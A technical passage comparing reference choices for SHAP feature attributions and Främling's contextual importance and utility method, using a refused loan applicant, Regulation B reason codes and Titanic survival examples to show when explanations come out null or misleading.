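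Kumar and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that Shapley values don't suit the goals people have for explanations. They drew on existing research and on examples such as the earlier one, in which a person with a high score might try to raise a feature that is already at its best value. The fraud study is consistent with their general doubt that Shapley values are useful, but it doesn't test that example, because analysts are judging cases, not trying to change their own outcomes.

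### Wording and labels

One simple fix is for lenders and software makers to name the reference, for example by changing the title from "Feature importance" to "How you differ from the average applicant". A zero is then easier to understand as "no difference", which should make the first mistake less likely. But the refused applicant still wouldn't know whether changing anything would help.

Showing the base value next to the prediction would explain the empty bars, because the applicant would see that both are 0.50. Designers should take both numbers from the model and not assume that near-zero scores mean they match. They do match for SHAP, apart from sampling error, but not always for LIME.

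A note saying "this case is close to typical" is riskier because it can be false. SHAP can also give zeros to very unusual cases, such as (0, 5) in the earlier product model, so the software would have to compare the case's feature values with the data before displaying the note. Even a true note could sound reassuring, although the lender refuses typical applicants.

Designers could warn people directly that a zero score doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. Xuan and colleagues doubt that such warnings are enough, because an explanation leaves out too many things to list and people may not know how to apply the warning. The length of the list is less of a problem for null explanations, because designers can anticipate the most likely mistakes. Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, and Främling's potential influence plot uses the same idea.

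For the refused applicant, a fuller note might read: "Your result is 0.50, the same as the average applicant's, so this chart has no difference to explain. Approval requires 0.60. The model uses all four features, and raising x₁ to 0.75 would be enough for approval." This note addresses all three mistakes, but the lender can't get most of this information from the scores. It would have to add its threshold and query the model about possible changes.

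Testing such a note would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people a refused applicant's null explanation with the usual title, with the reference named, or with the full note, and ask one question about each mistaken reading. About 288 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, going by the calculation Collaris and colleagues made for their own three-way comparison.

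## Comparing the case with a different reference

The refused applicant, who has 0.5 in every feature, and the average applicant both have predictions of 0.50. Approval requires 0.60, so comparing the two can't explain the refusal. The obvious remedy is to compare the refused applicant with someone the lender approved.

If the reference is instead an approved applicant with feature values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 and a prediction of 0.63, the score of x₁ becomes 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.08. The other scores are −0.03, −0.02 and 0, so the explanation is no longer null. The four scores add up to −0.13, which is the case's prediction of 0.50 minus the reference's 0.63.

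These scores still measure influence, not importance. Both applicants have the same x₄, so it scores zero, but raising it to 1 would close half of the refused applicant's 0.10 shortfall. x₂ scores −0.03 because the applicants differ by only 0.1 on it, but raising it to 1 would add 0.15 to the refused applicant's prediction.

Someone has to choose the reference, because a different approved applicant would also give different scores. Compared with one whose values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the refused applicant's scores are −0.20, 0, 0.06 and −0.01, so x₃ now counts in the refused applicant's favour.

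### Reasons for refusal under Regulation B

US credit rules already deal with this choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers what lenders must tell the people they refuse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and gives two ways to find them when the lender uses a credit scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The average can come from either of these groups:

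- applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score
- all applicants

The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

Some scoring systems add up separate points for each factor. In such a system, a factor's Shapley value is its points minus its average points in the background. Each of the two methods therefore ranks factors exactly as SHAP would with its reference group as the background, so choosing between them means choosing a background distribution.

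The running function is a system of this kind. The refused applicant earns 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 points, which are the averages for all applicants. No factor is therefore below average, so a comparison with all applicants gives the lender no reasons to disclose. The lender also refuses an applicant with 0.55 in every feature, even though they are above average on everything.

In a points system, comparing a refused applicant with applicants who just passed always finds at least one reason. The refused applicant's total is below the passing score and the group's average total isn't, so the applicant must score below the group's average on at least one factor. If the four features are independent and evenly spread, applicants who score exactly 0.60 have average feature values of about 0.66, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.53. Compared with this group, the refused applicant has attribution scores of −0.063,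 −0.023, −0.011 and −0.003, so the lender would list x₁ first.

The applicant may never learn which group the lender used. According to the commentary, a notice doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary doesn't mention Shapley values. Many machine learning models don't give each factor its own points, so a lender using one would probably have to rely on the allowance for similar methods.

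Both methods of comparison remain in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended on July 21, 2026. A final rule of April 2026 took effect that day, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule removed the "effects test" for discrimination, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special purpose credit programs. The bureau also withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the commentary still applies.

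### Choosing the comparison group

*The Explanation Game* argues that the explainee should choose the references deliberately, instead of leaving them as a technical setting. It proposes three steps:

1. Formulate a question that names the references. If grading software gives a student a B+, for example, the useful comparison is with work that got an A−, not with everyone's work.
2. Sample references from that group and estimate the Shapley values against each one separately.
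3. Summarise the results, after checking that the average doesn't hide large differences between references.

The paper applies this to a model that predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lender, will default. In its example, the scores explain the refusal of a high-income borrower whose predicted risk was 0.28. A positive score means that the feature raised the predicted risk.

| References | Average prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
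|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Three of the five features score zero when the reference is all applicants, but not when it is accepted applicants. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.0007, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. But the change is modest. Recently opened accounts still rank first by a wide margin, and we can't tell from either row what the borrower would have to change.

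The check in the third step matters because positive and negative scores from individual comparisons can cancel in the average. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Across five clusters of references grouped by similar scores, the hour's average score ranged from −247 to 140.

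Clustering would help the refused applicant in the same way. The average score for x₁ is about −0.1 against applicants with an x₁ above 0.5 and about 0.1 against those below 0.5. A chart with a bar for each group would show that x₁ matters, unlike a single bar of zero.

Some clusters produce null explanations. For a person with a low predicted chance of earning over $50,000, 55% of the references fell into a cluster where every score was between −0.01 and 0.02. These references resembled that person, and the paper calls them irrelevant.

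### A reference point on the decision boundary

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) build a single reference point for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network. They start from a neutrality value, the prediction at which the user's decision changes. For the lender this is 0.60.

Many different inputs give a prediction of 0.60, so the search is limited to inputs that treat the features alike. Every feature that raises the prediction must sit at the same quantile p of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers it must sit at 1 − p. The search starts at p = 0, where the prediction is lowest, and raises p until the prediction is close enough to the neutrality value.

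In the running example, each feature's value at quantile p is simply p, and so is the prediction. The search therefore stops at 0.6 for every feature. Against this point, the refused applicant scores −0.04, −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. The sum is exactly the shortfall of 0.10, and the scores are in the same ratio as the weights. (That ratio only appears because the applicant is equally far from the reference on every feature.)

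Izzo and colleagues prove that such a point exists for a network with one layer, if its activation function and the features' distributions meet certain conditions. For deeper networks, they work backwards through the layers and find a separate reference for each unit in the first hidden layer. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They leave regression models to future work.

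They tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets and on records of credit card clients. In one test, they removed features by replacing them with reference values and measured how far the prediction stayed from 50:50. Theirs was the only reference for which this distance fell steadily to zero on all the data. The distance is expected to reach zero because their reference is built to give a prediction of 50:50.

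In a more independent test, Izzo and colleagues replaced each case's top-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. An ordinary background distribution did best on the synthetic data, and the neutral point did best on the credit card data. They conclude that the two rank features equally well. The case for the neutral point therefore depends on what its scores mean rather than on better rankings.

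They also discuss using the training case furthest from the one being explained, which guarantees that the two differ. But for the refused applicant, the 16 rows in which every feature is 0 or 1 are tied for furthest, so x₁ could score either 0.2 or −0.2 depending on which one the software picks.

### The nearest approved applicants

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, choose a new background for each applicant. Among the training cases that got the opposite decision, their method, CF-SHAP, finds those nearest to the applicant, 100 by default, and uses them as the background distribution. Distance is the sum of the differences in quantile across all features. The idea is that people can learn more from similar applicants who succeeded than from very different ones.

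CF-SHAP also adds an arrow to each score. The arrow points up if the background's average value for that feature is higher than the applicant's, and down if it is lower. This gives a direction, which Shapley values lack, but it can fail if approved neighbours lie on both sides of the applicant. If a lender refused only applicants with an x between 0.4 and 0.6, someone at 0.5 could have neighbours that average exactly 0.5, and would then get no arrow even though a move in either direction would help.

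In Främling's data, 62 approved rows lie within a total distance of 0.35 from the refused applicant. With these rows as the reference, the scores are about −0.075, −0.027, −0.007 and −0.001. The rows differ from the applicant mainly in x₁, because raising x₁ leads to approval with the smallest change. As a result, x₁ gets a larger share of the total than its weight alone would give it.

To test whether such explanations help people, Albini and colleagues simulate applicants who act on them. Each applicant changes only the top few features that count against them, either in proportion to the features' scores or, in another version, in random proportions. The applicant keeps changing these features in the same proportions until the decision changes. A good explanation leads to a small total change, measured in quantiles.

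A null explanation gets the worst possible result on this test. No feature's score counts against the applicant, so the simulated person has nothing to change and never gets approved. Albini and colleagues assign such cases a value of minus infinity.

The same test works on the running example. The last column below shows the total change needed to bring the prediction to 0.60 if the refused applicant changes all four features in proportion to their scores. The smallest possible total change is 0.25, which comes from raising x₁ alone.

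| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No direction to follow |
| Approved applicant (0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | −0.080 | −0.030 | −0.020 | 0 | 0.29 |
| All applicants at 0.60 | −0.063 | −0.023 | −0.011 | −0.003 | 0.29 |
| Izzo and colleagues' neutral point | −0.040 | −0.030 | −0.020 | −0.010 | 0.33 |
| 62 nearest approved applicants | −0.075 | −0.027 | −0.007 | −0.001 | 0.28 |

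CF-SHAP comes closest to the easiest route, but the differences between the last four rows are small. They disappear if the applicant changes only the top-ranked feature, because x₁ ranks first in all four. For this applicant, replacing the average as the reference matters much more than which alternative the lender picks.

Albini and colleagues compared CF-SHAP with SHAP on three real data sets, two on loans and one on wine quality. They ran SHAP with three different backgrounds: the whole training set, the cases with the opposite label, and the cases with the opposite prediction. On all three data sets, CF-SHAP led to a lower cost than SHAP more often than a higher one, whichever background SHAP used.

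Some of that advantage may come from the arrows rather than the scores. CF-SHAP used arrows made for each case, while the other methods used one fixed set for everyone, based on how each feature correlates with the outcome in the training data. The test also scores methods on exactly what CF-SHAP was designed to do. No real applicants took part.

### Borderline applicants

If every reference has a passing prediction, a refused applicant's SHAP scores must add up to a negative number, so they can't all be zero, though they can still be very small. With a single reference point, the earlier bound on scores applies, and an applicant who nearly matches the reference gets a nearly null explanation.

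Suppose an applicant has values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55. The prediction is 0.595, and the lender refuses.

| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| All applicants at 0.60 | −0.023 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.002 | −0.005 |
| Izzo and colleagues' neutral point | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Four nearest approved applicants | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.001 | −0.013 |

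With the neutral point as the reference, the null explanation occurs for this applicant instead of the average one. Three scores are zero and the feature with the least weight gets a tiny score, although raising x₁ by only 0.0125 would be enough for approval. Using the four nearest approved applicants as the reference also gives very small scores, because each differs from this applicant by 0.05 in a single feature. Using 100 neighbours would give larger scores, but they would shrink again in a bigger data set where close neighbours are more common.

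When the applicant is compared with everyone at 0.60, the scores' sum is just as small as with the neutral point, but the individual scores are not small. This is because the applicant reaches nearly the same total as that group with less x₁ and more of the other three features than the group has on average. The explanation would be null only if all four of the applicant's values were close to the group's averages.

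Small scores are arguably less harmful here than for the average applicant. They correctly show that a borderline applicant was close to approval, which a lender could explain in words. But someone who takes a small score to mean "changing this won't help" would be badly wrong, since almost any improvement would reverse the decision.

### Real cases with average predictions

Sometimes we want to know why a prediction differs from the average. For this purpose, Hentschel proposes a background of real cases whose predictions are close to the average. An ordinary background has roughly the same average prediction, but it includes cases with very high and very low predictions.

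To build the reference, the software calculates the average prediction, then selects a fixed number of training cases, such as 100, with predictions closest to it. If the average for the selected cases is slightly off, the software shifts the selection toward higher or lower predictions until the two averages are as close as possible. Ordinary SHAP software then uses the selected cases as its background data.

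With Hentschel's background, all four of the refused applicant's scores remain zero, because applicants with a prediction near 0.50 average about 0.5 in every feature.

In other models, a case at the average prediction can get nonzero scores that cancel out. Hentschel's example is the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with both features standard normal, so the average prediction is 2. Hentschel's reported results imply that (x₁ − 1)² averages about 1.44 over the selected cases and x₂ about 0.56. These averages are enough to calculate the scores of any case, because the model adds up one term per feature. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂, in that order.

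| Case | Prediction | Single reference at the means | Ordinary background | Hentschel's background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | −0.44, −0.56 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | −0.44, 0.44 |
| (−0.20, 0.56) | 2 | 0.44, 0.56 | −0.56, 0.56 | 0, 0 |

The case with average features has a null explanation only when the reference is the single point at the means. With Hentschel's background, the case with a null explanation is at (−0.20, 0.56) instead. The model is far from flat there, since its prediction changes by about 2.4 for each unit of x₁.

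The main practical benefit of Hentschel's background is consistency, because it is the same every time for a given model and data set. On a model that recognises handwritten digits, explanations with random backgrounds of 100 images differed from each other by about 10% of their typical size and shared about 92% of their ten top-ranked pixels. A fixed background removes one source of random signs near zero, but the signs could still change if someone retrained the model or collected new data.

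Using real cases also avoids a weakness of constructed points, which can fall where there is little data. This happened when Hentschel, following Izzo and colleagues, built a single point with an average prediction for the example above. The average scores against that point were 1.68 for x₁ and −1.62 for x₂, compared with 0.62 and −0.56 against the real cases. However, even with real cases, SHAP combines feature values from the case and the background, so the model may have to make predictions for unrealistic combinations.

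An appendix adapts the method to decisions by selecting cases near the decision boundary instead. The refused applicant then gets roughly the same scores as with "all applicants at 0.60" above, and the comparison closely resembles Regulation B's comparison with applicants who just passed. With more than two classes, each pair has its own boundary, so someone must first choose which class to compare with the one the model chose.

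### References close to the case

Another proposal makes null explanations more common. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) argues that SHAP's usual background is too broad to show how a model behaves near one case. Its method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives each reference value a weight that falls with its distance from the case, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary SHAP, and all the scores approach zero as the bandwidth approaches zero.

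The motivating example for Neighbourhood SHAP is a model whose output jumps when x₁ crosses zero. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output is −4 on one side and 8 on the other. Ordinary SHAP gives x₁ the same score at every point on the same side. Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a large score near the jump and a small one far away, which the researchers consider an improvement. But a small score then means only that there is no jump nearby, and moving x₁ across zero would still change the output by 12.

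In the running example, an applicant with values of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 has ordinary SHAP scores of −0.08, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.01. With a narrow bandwidth, the neighbours' average values are the same as the applicant's, so all four scores are essentially zero. The same happens to every applicant who isn't close to the edge of the data, so null explanations, previously a problem for average applicants, now affect nearly everyone.

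Curved models do get nonzero scores, but these can be unrelated to how steep the model is. For f(x) = x² with neighbours spread evenly around x, the score is minus the variance of the neighbours' values, so it is the same at x = 0, where the slope is zero, as at x = 5, where the slope is 10.

A narrow neighbourhood can reveal effects that ordinary SHAP misses. In a model of daily bike rentals, a high temperature had a positive score with the usual background and a negative one with a narrow neighbourhood. This fits the idea that warm weather attracts cyclists but very hot weather doesn't. In the data, rentals rose with temperature overall (a correlation of 0.47) but fell very slightly with temperature among similarly hot days (−0.08). If the score changes smoothly with the bandwidth, it must be zero at some bandwidth in between, and a user who picked that bandwidth would see no influence.

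Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths. This takes little extra computation because the method reuses the same model outputs and changes only their weights.

They also rescale the scores so that explanations with different bandwidths are comparable. In their experiments, they divide each explanation's scores by the standard deviation across features unless they say otherwise, and they suggest dividing by the sum of the absolute scores as an alternative. Rescaling preserves the scores' proportions but hides how small they were. The refused applicant's exact scores are zero at every bandwidth, so rescaling them would mean dividing by zero. With sampled references, rescaling would turn tiny random scores into full-sized bars.

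## Contextual importance and utility, and the potential influence plot

Changing the reference can give the refused applicant nonzero scores, but those scores still measure influence. Främling proposes reporting importance as a separate number. Främling devised the method, Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), in the 1990s to explain the advice of decision support systems. It borrows from utility theory, which puts people's preferences on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

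### Importance, utility and influence

CIU varies one feature over its whole range while the case's other features keep their values. Call the lowest and highest outputs along the way minᵢ and maxᵢ, and the lowest and highest outputs the model can give for any case min and max. Främling then defines three quantities:

CI = (maxᵢ − minᵢ) / (max − min)

CU = (f(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

φ = CI × (CU − r)

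Contextual importance (CI) is the share of the model's output range a feature can cover in a given case. Contextual utility (CU) shows where the current output lies between the worst (0) and best (1) outputs the feature can produce. Contextual influence, φ, compares CU with a reference level r, which is 0.5 by default.

In the running example, changing x₁ can move the refused applicant's output between 0.30 and 0.70, and the model's full range is 0 to 1. CI is therefore 0.4, CU is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.5, and φ is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

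CU requires someone to decide which outputs are good. Främling points out that a house buyer may prefer low prices. A feature value with a CU of 0.9 for the seller then has a CU of 0.1 for the buyer, although its CI is the same for both.

φ alone does not determine CI and CU. An influence of 0.02 could come from a feature that hardly matters but has its best value (CI = 0.04, CU = 1), or from one that matters a lot but has a middling value (CI = 0.4, CU = 0.55).

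### When contextual influence is zero

If every feature's CU equals the reference level, every φ is zero and the explanation is null. With a reference level of 0.5, this happens when the output is halfway between the worst and best outputs that each feature can produce. The average case meets this condition only if its CU values also happen to be 0.5, as they are in the running example.

If the four features still run from 0 to 1 but have means of 0.2, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times (value − 0.2), while its contextual influence is its weight times (value − 0.5).

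| Case | Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features at 0.2 (average) | Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All features at 0.2 (average) | Contextual influence | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| All features at 0.5 | Shapley value | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| All features at 0.5 | Contextual influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting r to 0.2 would make the two methods agree here, but no single level makes them agree if the means differ. With means of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the average prediction is 0.47. Using that as the level gives the average case contextual influences of about −0.108, 0.099, 0.006 and 0.003, which add up to zero but aren't all zero. For a model of survival on the Titanic, Främling set the level to the average survival probability to match SHAP's reference. That aligns the base values, but doesn't guarantee that both methods give null explanations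 for the same cases.

### How the software finds the lowest and highest outputs

To estimate minᵢ and maxᵢ, Främling's Python package makes altered copies of the case:

1. For a categorical feature, it tries every possible value.
2. For a numerical feature, it tries the lowest and highest values, which it normally takes from the training data.
3. It adds random values in between until it has 100 copies, unless the user asks for more.
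4. It adds the original case, runs the model on everything, and keeps the lowest and highest outputs.

A user can take the model's full output range to be 0 to 1 if the output is a probability, or the lowest to the highest output in the training data if it isn't.

The estimate for a feature is exact if the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, because the extremes are then at the ends of the feature's range. Otherwise, the random values can miss a peak. If the output peaks in 1% of the feature's range, 98 random values will all miss the peak about 37% of the time. Such misses always make the estimated output range too narrow, and therefore CI too small.

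### What the plot shows

The potential influence plot shows a transparent bar for each feature, with a length equal to the feature's CI. A solid bar covers a fraction of the transparent bar equal to the feature's CU. For the refused applicant, the four transparent bars have lengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each is half covered.

| Feature | Length of bar | Filled part | Empty part |
|---|---|---|---|
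| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The filled part is how far the output would fall if the feature took its worst value, and the empty part is how far it would rise at the best value. The applicant is 0.10 short of approval, so improving any one feature whose empty part is at least 0.10 could be enough.

The plot doesn't show how the applicant compares with other people. If every feature had a mean of 0.2, this applicant would be well above average, and SHAP values would reflect that, but the bars in the plot would look the same.

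Another version of the plot uses colour instead of a filled part to show CU. Främling finds that this version shows the potential for change less clearly.

### Johnny D

Främling's main example is "Johnny D", the 8-year-old boy on the Titanic whose predicted chance of survival was 61.0%, compared with an average of 40.4%. The CI and CU values below come from the text version of the explanation. The other columns follow from these values, with the average, 0.404, as the reference level for φ.

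| Feature | CI | CU | Survival at worst value | Survival at best value | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0% | 67% | 0.339 |
| Sex | 0.27 | 0.00 | 61% | 88% | −0.109 |
| Parents and children aboard | 0.19 | 0.00 | 61% | 80% | −0.077 |
| Siblings aboard | 0.16 | 0.56 | 52% | 68% | 0.025 |
| Class | 0.08 | 0.13 | 60% | 68% | −0.022 |

(The table leaves out the fare, because its printed CU of 0.72 doesn't fit its label, "lower than average utility".)

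Age has by far the longest bar, and 91% of it is filled. Johnny's age is close to the best possible for his predicted survival, but a bad age would reduce that prediction to almost zero. The bar for sex is empty because being male is the worse of the two values.

The row for siblings is a small example of the problem with influence. Siblings and class have influences of about the same size, so their bars in an influence chart would be similar in length. But the number of siblings is twice as important as class, and can move the prediction by 16 percentage points.

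Readers shouldn't add up the empty parts of the bars. Adding the five empty parts here to the prediction would give Johnny a 127% chance of survival. Each bar is calculated with the other features held fixed, and changing one feature can alter how much the others can affect the prediction. According to Främling, having one sibling aboard was better than having none for a boy of Johnny's age, but at most other ages it was better to have none.

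The text version turns the numbers into phrases, such as "high importance" for age, using thresholds that the user can set. In *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, gender is "very important" in one explanation and "slightly important" in another, although its CI is 0.334 in both. The numbers should therefore stay next to the words, as they do in these examples.

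### Groups of features

CIU can also vary several features together and give the group its own CI and CU. Främling uses this for a model that predicts house prices from 80 features, too many for one readable chart. The first chart shows groups such as "Garage" and "Basement", and a second shows the features inside a chosen group. Grouping also helps with correlated features, which may each have little importance alone but a lot together.

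Groups of features can also be important but have almost no influence. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* explains an earlier model's prediction that Johnny D had a 63.6% chance of survival. The FAMILY group combines siblings with parents and children, and the WEALTH group combines fare with class. The reference level is 0.5.

| Group | CI | CU | φ from the formula | φ as printed |
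|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMILY | 0.498 | 0.510 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| WEALTH | 0.388 | 0.526 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

FAMILY could move the prediction by almost 50 percentage points, yet its influence is only 0.005. Having no siblings aboard was close to the best value, with an influence of 0.126, while having no parents aboard was the worst, with −0.122. The paper warns that such small group influences would give the false impression that the groups don't matter. The printed influences of 0.08 and 0.04 are too large, so the warning is even more justified.

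Doubling the formula's results would give 0.010 and 0.020, which doesn't match the printed numbers either. Doubling does seem to explain the Titanic and census tables that Främling published in 2023. There, Johnny's age has a CI of 0.637 and a CU of 0.899, which should give an influence of 0.254, but the table has 0.508. The likely cause is an earlier definition from 2022, which multiplied φ by 2 to make it range from −1 to 1. The tables for the two test functions in the same 2023 paper don't have this factor.

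The doubling affects comparisons between methods. For marital status in the census case, the printed contextual influence is 0.520 and the Shapley value is 0.272, so CIU seems to assign almost twice as much influence. The formula gives 0.260, close to the Shapley value.

### Comparing two cases

Since r can be any number from 0 to 1, a user can set it to the CU values of another case. Främling uses this to explain why a model priced one house at $740,222 and another at $568,000. The basement of the first house came out about 14% better, though Främling admits it isn't obvious what 14% means for a basement.

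When the refused applicant is compared with the approved applicant from the previous section, whose values were 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the contextual influences are −0.08, −0.03, −0.02 and 0, the same as the Shapley values against that applicant. The two methods can differ for models with interactions. For example, if the model is the product x₁x₂, with both features between 0 and 1, the prediction for (0.5, 0.5) is 0.75 lower than for (1, 1). SHAP attributes half of this difference to each feature. Contextual influence gives each feature 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, which leaves a third of the difference unexplained.

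### When the potential influence plot is blank

Främling states that the potential influence plot "avoids null explanations". It does for the refused applicant, but it can be blank for other cases.

The model x₁ AND x₂ returns 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so both CIs are zero, and CU is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The plot has no bars, although changing both inputs would raise the output to 1. Only the joint CI of the two features, which is 1, captures this joint effect.

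SHAP gives nonzero scores here. If the background contains all four input combinations in equal numbers, the base value is ¼. Adding either feature first lowers the average output to 0, and adding the other then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores −⅛.

In 2022, Främling published a table that includes the mirror image of this example. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1), both CIs are zero and the software returns "NaN" (not a number) for both CUs. Främling used the table to show that importance depends on the context and didn't discuss the empty chart.

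| Model | Case | Reference for SHAP | Shapley values | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | All at 0.5 | All rows | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 each |
| x₁x₂, features from −5 to 5 | (0, 5) | Mean 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, undefined |
| "Exclusive or" | (1, 1) | Point (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AND | (0, 0) | All combinations | −⅛, −⅛ | 0, 0 | Undefined |
| OR | (1, 1) | All combinations | ⅛, ⅛ | 0, 0 | Undefined |

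In the first three rows, CIU assigns nonzero importance even though every Shapley value is zero. In the last two rows, the potential influence plot is blank but SHAP's chart isn't.

A lender could easily have a rule like AND, such as approving only applicants with both a steady income and a clean credit record. An applicant with neither would get a blank potential influence plot and might conclude that nothing would help. The OR case resembles a confident prediction supported by several pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own. No single feature can change such a prediction, so all the bars are short.

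The earlier count of functions with four yes-or-no features gives a rough idea of how the two methods compare. No case in that count can have an exactly null SHAP explanation. But in about 6.2% of the cases, no single change alters the output, so the potential influence plot is blank. (The rate for trained models could be very different.)

Checking pairs of features would solve the AND example. Ten features have 45 pairs and 30 have 435, which is manageable, but a rule could also require three or more changes at once. Främling's groups wouldn't reliably catch these combinations, because the groups follow everyday concepts. If one half of a rule concerns the garage and the other half the basement, neither group on its own would reveal it. Främling mentions that groups could reflect dependencies between features, but prefers to focus on what the people receiving the explanation need.

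### Extreme values

CI depends on the lowest and highest values of a feature, so a single unusual row can change it a lot. If we add one row to the 194,481 in the running example, with x₁ = 2 and the other features at 0.5, the model's highest output rises to 1.1, and x₁ can now move the refused applicant's output between 0.3 and 1.1. The CI of x₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.73, its CU falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and its contextual influence changes from 0 to −0.18, although the applicant and the model are the same. The Shapley value of x₁ changes by only 0.000003.

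A similar effect seems to occur in real data. Främling compared three measures of importance over the whole census data set. Capital gains accounted for 29.9% of the total importance under CI, 14.0% under Shapley values, and 9.9% under a method that shuffles the feature's values. A large capital gain greatly raises the predicted chance of a high income, and CI includes the full size of that effect even though most people have no capital gains.

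Whether that is a flaw depends on the question. Someone asking what could change a prediction may want to know about rare values. An applicant looking for realistic advice probably doesn't, so a narrower range, such as the middle 90% of the data, would be more useful. The Python package lets users supply their own ranges.

The earlier Titanic explanations also show how sampling can miss an extreme. One explanation gives fare a CI of 0.166 and a CU of 0.434. Another gives it a CI of 0.66 within WEALTH, equivalent to 0.256 of the full range, and a CU of 0.281. Converted back into predictions, these values put the lowest survival chance at 56% in both explanations, but the highest at 73% in the first and 82% in the second. The sampling for the first explanation probably missed a narrow range of fares with especially high predictions. At least for models with narrow peaks, this conflicts with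 the 2023 paper's conclusion that CIU's results vary little or not at all between runs.

### Unrealistic inputs

Changing one feature and keeping the rest can create people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output may be meaningless. Främling notes that SHAP and LIME have the same problem. But both combine many altered cases in an average or a regression, while CIU keeps only the lowest and highest outputs, so one impossible case can determine the length of a bar.

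Främling argues that this isn't an issue if the model's output never goes below the true minimum or above the true maximum, as with most tree-based models. For other models, a CI or CU outside the range from 0 to 1 can be a sign that something is wrong. Främling suggests using only inputs close to the training data, but leaves that to later research.

Even a prediction within the model's range can make a bar too long. A forest might predict 80% for a combination of feature values that no real person could have. Johnny D's class may be an example. In the 2024 explanation, first class is nearly the worst option for him (CU = 0.13). But his fare is kept at 72, so he is compared with children who paid a first-class fare to travel in a lower class. With the 2023 model, the same class was good for him (CU = 0.698).

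### What-if curves

A what-if curve plots the model's output against one feature while the others keep their values. Främling's papers call it an input-output plot, and other researchers call it an individual conditional expectation or ceteris paribus plot. CI and CU both come from this curve. Its height, as a share of the model's range, is CI, and the position of the present output between the curve's lowest and highest points is CU. (A partial dependence plot looks similar but averages over many cases, so CI and CU for one case can't be read from it.)

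The curve also shows where the best and worst values are, which the potential influence plot leaves out. In the case at 0.63, 0.63, 0.59 and 0.81 of Främling's non-linear function, x₁ has a CI of 0.300 and a CU of 0.416, so there is plenty of room for improvement. An explainee might try raising x₁ as far as possible. The curve would show that this is the worst choice:

| Value of x₁ | Change in output |
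|---|---|
| 0.63 (present) | 0 |
| 0.80 (best) | +0.55 |
| 1.00 (worst) | −0.39 |

For the refused applicant, the curve for x₁ is a straight line that rises from an output of 0.30 to 0.70 and crosses the approval threshold at x₁ = 0.75. This gives the applicant a specific target, whereas the half-filled bar shows only that x₁ is worth changing.

However, each feature needs its own curve. With 30 features, a potential influence plot helps by showing which curves are worth viewing. Single-feature curves are also flat in the AND example, so they don't show the effect of changing features together. The Python package can also draw surface plots, which show two features at a time.

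### Counterfactual explanations

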